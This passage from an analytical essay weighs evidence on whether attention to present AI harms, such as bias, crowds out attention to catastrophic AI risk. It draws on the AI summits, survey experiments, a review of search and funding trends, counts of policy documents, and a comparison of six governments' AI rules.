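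Other experts who wanted more from the Seoul summit did not complain about its breadth. The Star's *World leaders must 'get serious' about AI and its risk* (2024) describes a paper in which leading researchers called for risk assessments with enforceable consequences and far more money for oversight. Stuart Russell, one of the best-known of these researchers, contrasted strict government regulation with voluntary codes written by industry.

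The change was much sharper in Paris in February 2025. France called its meeting the AI Action Summit, and existential risk was no longer the central topic. Fortune (2025) reports that the United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration, which called for responsible AI development. Britain said, among other reasons, that the text did not adequately address national security. This is some evidence for dilution, since a government that wanted firmer language on security found the broad text too weak.

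Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) defends the Paris summit's move away from existential risk, arguing that with resources shrinking, policymakers should spend most of their time and energy on more urgent harms. That comes close to recommending crowding out. But the commentary appeared five months after the summit, too late to influence it. It also relied on a forecast that dangerous capabilities were still remote. Little more than a year later, OpenAI judged that Astra had crossed OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

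India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit, with people, planet and progress as its themes. Over the four meetings, "safety" went from the title of the event to one topic among many. This can fairly be called dilution, but it is less clear that the lost attention went to bias or consumer protection, since ministers use words like "action" and "impact" when they want to attract investment.

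### Competition and the loss of both agendas

Present harms lost more ground than catastrophic risk in 2025, when they should have gained ground if they had been pushing it aside. Days after the Paris summit, Britain's institute dropped bias from its focus but kept security risks, and the American institute made much the same change by June. The Axios report names innovation, national security and competition as the forces behind the White House's AI policy. Two of those leave room for testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack, but none leaves much room for work on fairness.

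The politicisation argument also implies that both kinds of work will suffer together, because opponents of diversity policies will attack everything called safety. This makes the two explanations hard to separate in the United States, where Trump's officials complained about social agendas and barriers to American leadership at the same time. They are easier to separate in the case of the G7's 2025 statement, which left out the word "safety". Most of the governments behind it did not oppose diversity policies, so a dispute over "woke AI" is a poor explanation for the omission.

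In Washington, politicisation probably did some harm of its own. NIST had no economic reason to remove "AI safety" from a list of scientists' skills along with "AI fairness". But the hostility was towards work on diversity and content moderation, which covers only some present harms. Nelson had pointed out that both parties worry about fraud and young people's mental health, and even Trump's plan to override state AI laws would leave child safety laws in place.

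## What do experiments and comparisons between governments show?

If people had a fixed amount of worry about AI, a news story about biased hiring software would make them less worried about catastrophe. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people to read different stories. Most of their experiments have instead tested whether stories about catastrophe distract people from present harms, because that complaint is better known.

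### Headlines about extinction and headlines about bias

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June. In each experiment, one group read five headlines and their opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would react to the content and not the writing.

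Participants then rated existential and immediate harms from AI. In the February study, they rated only how capable AI was of causing these harms. In the May study, they instead rated how likely the harms were within ten years and how large their impact would be. In the June study, they rated all three.

| Effect of reading existential-risk headlines on | Earlier study | June study |
|---|---|---|
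| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42, just short of significance after correction | +0.11, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |

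The correction is necessary because the researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, about three of the 69 tests would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

The best evidence for the distraction argument is the fall of 0.42 in the May study, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less. But the result did not reappear in the larger June sample, and every other estimate for immediate harms is positive. The headlines clearly made people more worried about existential risk, and there is no consistent sign that they made anyone less worried about bias or job losses. In all groups, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

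These are ratings, so a participant can give both kinds of harm a high score, whereas a finance minister with one budget has to trade spending on one against spending on the other. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank harms, which forces a choice, but their article concentrates on the ratings. The participants were also members of the public who had just read a few headlines, not officials deciding what to work on over several years.

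*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI systems as human, makes the same distinction. It takes the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they do not show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes likewise said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, goes further and takes the study to show that the distraction claim is false. That conclusion is too strong, unless the claim is only about public opinion.

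### Has anyone tested the reverse effect?

Hoes and Gilardi's data can be used to test the crowding-out claim, at least for public opinion. One group in their experiment read only about immediate harms and also rated existential risk. If reading about bias makes people think less about catastrophe, this group should have rated existential risk lower than the control group did.

The article plots the average ratings of every group in the June study, but it discusses only the effect of the existential-risk headlines and gives no coefficient for the reverse effect. The data and code are public on Harvard Dataverse, so anyone could calculate that coefficient. If the four groups in June were equal in size, each had about 1,200 people. Comparing two groups of that size would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.11 standard deviations, which is very small relative to the normal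 variation in people's answers.

Only one experiment seems to report a result for the reverse effect, and it is far smaller. *Are AI safety and AI ethics memetic rivals* describes a survey that Friedrich ran in 2023 as a four-week project for a course on AI governance. The survey had 82 respondents, according to his summary, *More evidence x risk amplifies action against current AI*. Some answered questions about AI safety first, and others answered questions about AI bias first. Friedrich then compared how important the two groups thought each problem was and how much they supported policy and research funding for it.

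Starting with either AI safety or bias did not reduce concern about the other on any of these measures. The only significant effect was that people who began with AI safety supported policies against bias more strongly (a coefficient of 0.23).

The second result counts against the crowding-out claim, but a survey this small could easily have missed a real effect. With 41 people in each group, it would have detected a fall of 0.3 standard deviations only about a quarter of the time. Answering some questions about bias is also a much weaker influence than years of news about it.

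Friedrich also found that people who were more concerned about safety tended to be more concerned about bias, with a correlation of 0.28. With 82 people, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.47. We would expect a positive correlation if the two worries reinforce each other, but also if some people worry about technology in general. A scandal over bias could still draw some of those people's attention away from catastrophic risk.

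A reader of Friedrich's summary raised a different objection, that some policies conflict. People worried about catastrophe might want only a few companies to build frontier models, since that makes a race less likely, whereas people worried about present harms might not want so much power in so few hands. Friedrich's side suggested in reply that competition law could deal with the concentration of power. The conflict is real, but it is over what to do rather than how much attention each problem gets, so it would remain even if both groups had unlimited time and money.

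Newer studies have mostly asked which worries make people act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argues that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, and that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. This agrees with the British trial, in which extinction did less than any other harm to move people to act. Several of the researchers work for groups that want more public pressure on AI policy, so they hope that people who start by worrying about jobs will come to support stronger rules in general.

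Talking about present harms might build support for a law on frontier AI models, but someone who is angry about losing her job to software may want help with retraining and have no interest in testing whether those models could help someone make biological weapons. To find out, researchers would have to show people a message about job losses and then ask whether they support the law.

### Grunewald's five kinds of evidence

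Häggström cites one attempt to look for evidence of distraction without using a survey, a 2023 review by Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and places himself closer to those concerned about catastrophe. Extinction from AI had suddenly become a major news story that spring, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and two open letters warned of AI's dangers. Grunewald asked whether present harms received less attention or money afterwards.

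Grunewald looked first at policy, and noted that President Biden's October 2023 executive order addressed present harms. He counted the Bletchley summit as some evidence that concern about extinction distracts from those harms, since three of its four discussions of risk were close to what people worried about extinction focus on. But he thought an international meeting would naturally choose risks that cross borders.

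He then found that Google searches for algorithmic bias and AI ethics had continued to rise since the spring. He also built a statistical model to separate the effect of interest in extinction from that of interest in AI generally. An increase of one standard deviation in searches about extinction was associated with a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. For most topics, he couldn't distinguish the effect from zero.

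Critics such as Meredith Whittaker and Emily Bender also seemed to gain Twitter followers faster during and after the wave of coverage. Funding also continued. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League and $1.1 million over two years to the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded. In November ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms.

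His last comparison was with environmentalism, where people seldom complain that climate change distracts from air pollution, even though dirty air contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide. He found this less reassuring than it sounds, because hardly any environmentalists care about present damage but doubt the longer-term dangers, so few have a reason to complain.

The main problem with all this evidence is that ChatGPT's release brought new attention to everything connected with AI. A researcher on bias could have gained followers in 2023 even if she had lost some because of talk of extinction. Grunewald tried to allow for general interest in AI in his search model, but the model assumes that the remaining causes are unrelated to each other, which he admitted isn't accurate. A lawsuit by artists, for example, might raise searches for copyright in a week when nobody was discussing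 extinction. The grants are weak evidence too, because foundations can take many months to decide and may have chosen the recipients before the news coverage began.

One pattern in Grunewald's searches looks like present harms crowding out extinction risk. After the spring of 2023, interest in present harms kept rising while interest in extinction fell. But interest in almost any big news story falls once it is no longer new, which could explain the decline even if stories about bias had no effect. The review is also three years old.

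### Does the result hold in reverse?

Most of this evidence is about how talk of catastrophe affects concern about present harms. It is somewhat relevant to the crowding-out claim, because the simplest arguments for crowding out in either direction depend on the same assumption.

If the public's attention to AI is fixed, more attention to either present harms or catastrophic risk must reduce attention to the other. For example, if the public has 100 points of attention, with 60 on present harms and 40 on catastrophe, news that raises catastrophe to 50 must reduce present harms to 50. A scandal over biased software that instead raises present harms to 70 must reduce catastrophe to 30.

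Suppose concern about catastrophe rises to 50 while concern about present harms stays at 60. Total concern has grown to 110, so it wasn't fixed. Hoes and Gilardi found roughly this pattern, which removes the simplest reason to expect crowding out in public opinion.

Displacement could still happen in only one direction:

| | Present harms | Catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any news | 60 | 40 | 100 |
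| After news about catastrophe | 60 | 50 | 110 |
| After news about biased software | 70 | 35 | 105 |

Total attention rises in both cases, but only the news about bias reduces attention to catastrophe. An experiment that tested only the news about catastrophe would miss this displacement.

Attention to present harms could weaken concern about existential risk, partly because present harms are easier to picture. Someone who reads about a program that rejects qualified women may come to think of AI as faulty office software, which is hard to imagine taking over a power grid. In the February study, headlines about extinction also made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm, perhaps because the headlines made it seem powerful. A story about a stupid mistake might not make AI seem powerful. People also seem less convinced of existential risk than of present harms, so their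 concern about it may be easier to weaken.

Attention to present harms could just as easily make people more concerned about catastrophic risk. A person who learns that a company sold biased software may trust the company less when it says its frontier models are safe. It is hard to know whether this reaction is more common than the opposite one without the missing coefficient from Hoes and Gilardi's data.

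The two problems might also compete for things other than concern. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) describe the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety as a struggle over scarce resources, including public attention and funding. The experiments suggest that public attention is less scarce than this implies. But they don't show whether the two problems compete for funding or officials' time, which can be fixed in amount even when concern is not.

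### What AI laws and policy papers cover

Another way to look for crowding out is to count which risks government documents cover. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group, used a language model to check about 1,000 documents in the AGORA archive against a list of 24 risks. The archive contains laws and proposals, mostly from the US federal government.

The five risks that the most documents cover are attacks on AI systems, governance failures, unreliable performance, loss of privacy, and lack of transparency. The five that the fewest documents cover are AI welfare, dangers from interacting AI agents, the devaluation of human work and culture, concentration of power, and environmental harm.

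Present harms do not seem to have prevailed over catastrophic risks. Of the five most common risks, only privacy is plainly a present harm, and discrimination is not among the five. The five least common include environmental damage and the devaluation of human work, which critics of extinction talk often raise. Weapons and cyberattacks are in neither group.

The most common subjects also don't clearly belong to either side. A rule that makes developers protect a model from tampering can prevent fraud as well as an attack on a power station. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found a similar overlap in research when they compared 1,770 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety. Both fields work on transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. The totals are nearly equal because of how the researchers chose the papers, so they don't show that the fields are the same size.

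The MIT AI Risk Initiative also found that the language model it used for the count tends to overstate coverage when a document uses the vocabulary of governance. On its *AI Governance Map* page, the initiative adds that the model doesn't handle "governance failure" well enough for that risk's high ranking to be reliable.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), a more detailed study, supports the general pattern. It examined 684 federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026, measuring the share that mention each risk and, among those, the share that describe detailed measures against it. The second share is below half for nearly every risk. Security and reliability again get more attention than social and environmental harms.

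They also compared the documents with a survey in which experts rated, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable each economic sector is to each risk. They rescaled each rating *v* to (*v* − 1)/4, which runs from 0 to 1, and subtracted the share of documents on that risk that also mention the sector. With invented figures, if experts gave healthcare a 4 for privacy, the rating would become 0.75. If 30 of 100 documents on privacy mentioned healthcare, the gap would be 0.75 − 0.30 = 0.45. Nearly all the gaps are positive because few documents mention every sector, so only the ranking of the gaps is very informative.

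Finance and healthcare got less attention than their ratings would suggest, while national security was among the sectors that got the most. If concern about present harms had dominated federal AI policy, we would expect more attention to banks and hospitals, where software already helps decide who gets a loan or treatment. But the archive leaves out laws that apply to everyone, and banks and hospitals are subject to many of those.

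Experts rank catastrophic dangers among their top concerns. In the same survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three risks that concerned them most for the years up to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, ahead of concentration of power at 23.5%, while 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities. If everyone had picked at random, each risk would have got 12.5%. It would therefore be fair to criticize governments if they wrote very little about weapons.

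Even then, a small share of documents on catastrophic risk would not show crowding out. Suppose a government has ten documents on AI. Nine are guidance from different agencies on subjects such as hiring, housing and schools, and one is a law that makes every frontier developer test its models for biological weapons risks. Only 10% of the documents deal with catastrophe, but that law covers all the companies that matter. Many agencies need to write about discrimination because it can happen in any industry, while one good law might be enough for the few companies that build frontier models.

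The counts also give failed proposals the same weight as laws in force, and they don't show what officials would have written instead. If the housing agency had not published its guidance on tenant screening, it very probably would not have written a paper on engineered viruses.

One finding gives some support to the middle version of the claim, which is about the form of laws. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that documents mention risks most often at the stages of deploying and monitoring an AI system. But, as in the EU, product-safety law could produce the same emphasis without any concern about bias.

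### Six governments compared

If rules on present harms crowd out rules on frontier risk, governments with more of one should tend to have less of the other. The table below covers China and five governments described in earlier sections.

China's binding AI rules mostly cover services offered to the public. Since March 2022, companies that recommend content by algorithm have had to let users turn off personalized recommendations. Since January 2023, providers of deepfake tools have had to label output that could mislead people. The Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to prevent discrimination, including when they choose training data. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment.

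The Interim Measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public, so they leave out much internal deployment. A national standards committee discussed weapons and loss of control in a non-binding 2024 framework. China does not appear to have a binding law aimed specifically at these dangers in frontier models. The government's wish to control what people read and say explains its rules better than a campaign for fairness does.

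| Government | Binding AI rules on present harms | Binding AI rules on frontier risk |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes: bans now, duties on hiring and credit from December 2027 | Yes: duties since August 2025 |
| UK | No AI-specific law on hiring or credit | No |
| US federal government | Few, such as a 2025 law on intimate images that covers deepfakes | No |
| California | Yes: laws on deepfakes, though its main bill on automated decisions was still pending at the end of 2025 | Yes: SB 53, since January 2026 |
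| Colorado | Yes: a notice-based law passed in May 2026 | No |
| China | Yes: recommendations, deepfakes and generative AI services | No law specific to frontier models |

Only Colorado and China fit the crowding-out claim, since they have rules on present harms but no frontier law. The EU and California have both, while Britain and the US federal government have little or nothing of either. No government in the table has a frontier law without rules on present harms, a combination we would expect to see somewhere if each kind of rule made the other less likely.

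So the two kinds of rule go together slightly more often than not, but this could be due to chance. If we count the US federal government as having no present-harm rules and assign the two frontier laws at random, both go to governments with present-harm rules 40% of the time. If we count its law on intimate images as a present-harm rule, the figure rises to 67%. Even a perfect match, with three governments having both kinds of rule and three having neither, would occur by chance one time in twenty.

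The result also depends on which cases are included. Adding New York and Illinois, which have both kinds of law, would make the table less favorable to the crowding-out claim, while adding more places like Colorado would make it more favorable. The six cases also aren't independent, since Colorado's original law drew on a Californian proposal and both states have to consider what the federal government might do.

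A larger table might still be misleading, because some governments are more inclined to regulate technology than others. Suppose the EU is willing to put ten units of effort into AI rules, six on present harms and four on frontier risk, while Britain is willing to put in only two, one on each. The EU then does more on both, even though every unit it spent on hiring software could have gone to frontier models. A comparison between governments would not show this crowding out within the EU.

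Differences in local interests can be mistaken for crowding out. Many frontier developers are based in California, so its legislators have a reason to write a law for them. Colorado's legislators have much less reason to, and might never have passed a frontier law even if they had ignored discrimination. A better comparison would follow many similar states for several years and check whether those that passed a law on present harms then became slower to introduce and pass frontier bills. Only three American states are known to have passed a frontier law, which is still too few for this comparison.
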